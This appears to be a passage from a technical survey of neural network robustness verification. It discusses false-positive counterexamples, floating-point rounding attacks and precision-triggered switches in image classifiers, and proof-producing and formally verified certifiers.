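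The assumption can also fail at the smaller radii that researchers use. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert, or oracle, list every label that a counterexample could reasonably have. If the network's answer is on the list, the counterexample is a false positive. In one example, an altered 0 also resembles a 6, and the network classifies it as a 6.

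People could not judge thousands of images, so Afzal and colleagues used other classifiers as the oracle. They accepted a label if at least three of nine classifiers chose it for MNIST, or four of thirteen for CIFAR-10. They then ran α,β-CROWN on three networks for each dataset, with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. By this test, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives. The paper's headline rates of 6.9% and 1.95% each match the rate for a single network.

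The classifiers were a poor substitute for human checking. Afzal and colleagues checked the counterexamples for one MNIST network by hand and found 79 false positives among 695, or 11.4%. The paper prints 12.86%, which does not match its own counts. The classifiers had missed 44 of the 79. For one CIFAR-10 network, they had missed 27 of 35 false positives.

Afzal and colleagues also weakened the property itself, letting the network give any label that the oracle accepted for the original image. Over the six MNIST experiments, the number of proofs rose from 1,572 to 1,682. But if the oracle accepts both 1 and 7 for an image, the network may switch between them anywhere in the ball, even at a point where the digit is plainly a 1.

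Some properties come closer to correctness. One of the nine that engineers wrote for ACAS Xu, cited by Cordeiro and colleagues, is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such rules specify what the output should be, but only for situations that someone thought to describe. ACAS Xu is unusual because its designers also had a table of scores for the whole input space.

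Writing a property down can introduce further mistakes. Cordeiro and colleagues note that stating the robustness of one MNIST image took a couple of thousand lines in the first version of the competition's query language, which could not express global robustness without special tools. In version 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, a query can refer to several runs of the same network.

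A wrong specification affects all four kinds of guarantee, because they all concern the same margin and region. If the label is wrong, switching from a sample or an attack to a proof does not help.

### Rounding errors near the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference between the real-valued function in a proof and the deployed program, which rounds its calculations. They attacked networks that MIPVerify, the complete verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, had verified as robust around particular images.

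1. Start from an image that the verifier proves robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Ask the verifier for the input in the ball with the smallest margin. The margin there is positive but tiny.
3. Make random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that input, staying inside the ball, until the deployed program misclassifies it.

They tried 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of convolution, the operation that applies the same small filter across an image. They found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest implementation, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

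The attack used images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, and in the published examples the wrong class led by less than 0.001. An ordinary image with a larger minimum margin would withstand errors of this size. A verifier could allow for rounding errors by requiring the margin to exceed a proved limit on them. Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc adjustments are not enough, and recommend either modelling the arithmetic soundly or using quantised networks.

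### The same weights in different environments

An attacker who chooses a network's weights can make rounding errors large. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 instead of the 1 it gives in 64-bit arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built neurons that compute such sums and added them to an MNIST classifier as switches, along with neurons that change the classifier's decisions when the switch is on. One of the resulting networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

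The order of addition can also work as a switch. For example, if a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴, a 32-bit program gets 512. If it adds 2²⁴ before the ones instead, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once. In one environment, a network with a simpler switch of this kind classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

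Interval arithmetic may not cover these differences. If a verifier adds the numbers in the written order, its lower and upper bounds are both 512. This is the exact answer, but the bounds exclude the 0 that another program computes. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-valued function, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program can produce.

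Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, including versions of β-CROWN and MIPVerify, on the first 100 MNIST test images. All ten missed both the network that reacts to a precision different from the verifier's and the network with the 512 ones, although the latter's fault appeared in none of the eight environments they tried. All ten caught the easiest of the three order-based switches, and four caught the next easiest, partly by luck.

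To be practically sound, a verifier would have to model the number format, rounding rule and order of operations in the deployed program. If these never vary, interval propagation that follows the same steps gives valid bounds. If the order can vary from run to run, the verifier has to account for every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard. They offer no practically sound verifier and expect any such tool to need strong assumptions about where the network runs.

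A verifier also needs a precise description of the network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers work on the network translated into ONNX, a standard file format that has no formal semantics. The ONNX documentation describes convolution in one sentence, without a formula.

Execution errors matter most for direct proofs and proofs by mathematical induction, because these usually treat the network as a real-valued function. The other methods, such as enumerating all inputs, attacking the network or sampling at random, can and often do run the deployed program itself. Their results then include its rounding, but only for the environment where it ran. For example, testing the order-sensitive network on single images would not have revealed how it behaves on batches.

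### Counterexamples close to the boundary

Checking counterexamples in the verification competition raises the same problem. The 2026 rules allow a small tolerance on the output but none on the input, because an input tolerance would enlarge the region being checked. Suppose the region in the toy network runs from 0 to 0.3249. The lowest margin in that region is 0.01, so the property holds. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, the input 0.325 would count as inside the region and the property would fail.

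Ladner and colleagues say they kept the tolerance on the output because a genuine counterexample near the boundary can get a slightly different score in the organisers' program than in the verifier. An exact rule would penalise the verifier for that difference.

Suppose the toy network's correct class scores 1.00005. The lowest margin is then 0.00005, so the property holds, but a tool that rounds badly might report x = 0.33 as a counterexample. When the organisers run the network on that input, the margin is within 10⁻⁴ of the zero needed for a counterexample, so the tool earns its points. A tool that reports "proved" also keeps its points.

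The organisers recalculate every output with a fixed version of one program, so anyone can reproduce their decision. But that program also rounds, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample might be valid in one implementation but not another.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Most verifiers report "proved" without supporting evidence, and SoundnessBench showed that such reports can be false. A proof-producing verifier also outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check. In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou.

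For branch and bound, the proof is the tree of cases. Each branch ends in a set of linear inequalities that a counterexample would have to satisfy. If these inequalities have no solution, then by Farkas's lemma some non-negative multipliers combine them into a contradiction, and the verifier records those multipliers.

Suppose the toy network's correct class scores 1.5 and the middle unit is off. Then x ≤ 0.33, the third unit is also off, and the first unit's output satisfies a₁ ≤ x/33. The margin is 1.5 − 100a₁, so a counterexample would need 100a₁ ≥ 1.5. Multiplying a₁ ≤ x/33 by 100 and x ≤ 0.33 by 100/33, then adding the results, gives 100a₁ ≤ 1. This contradicts 100a₁ ≥ 1.5, so this case contains no counterexample.

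A checker has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that each inequality follows from the network and the region, and that the multipliers produce a contradiction. It does not search, and it can use exact fractions, which prevents rounding errors in the verifier from leading to false proofs. But storing and checking a large tree may take a lot of time and memory. A checked proof of this kind still concerns the real-valued function, so it does not rule out failures like those Szász and colleagues produced.

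Developers can instead prove that the verifier is correct. Athavale and colleagues checked the central theorems behind TwoSafe with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This gives strong grounds to trust the method but does not rule out a bug in TwoSafe's code.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, verified the code as well. Their program certifies each decision as the network makes it, using a quick calculation that the network is designed to allow. They wrote the program in Dafny, a programming language that checks a program against its specification. They also showed that attackers could exploit earlier certifiers of this type. Some of these relied on power iteration, which estimates how much a layer can magnify a change by repeatedly multiplying by the layer's weights. The estimate approaches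 the true value from below, so a program that stops early can underestimate the network's sensitivity and certify a radius that is too large.
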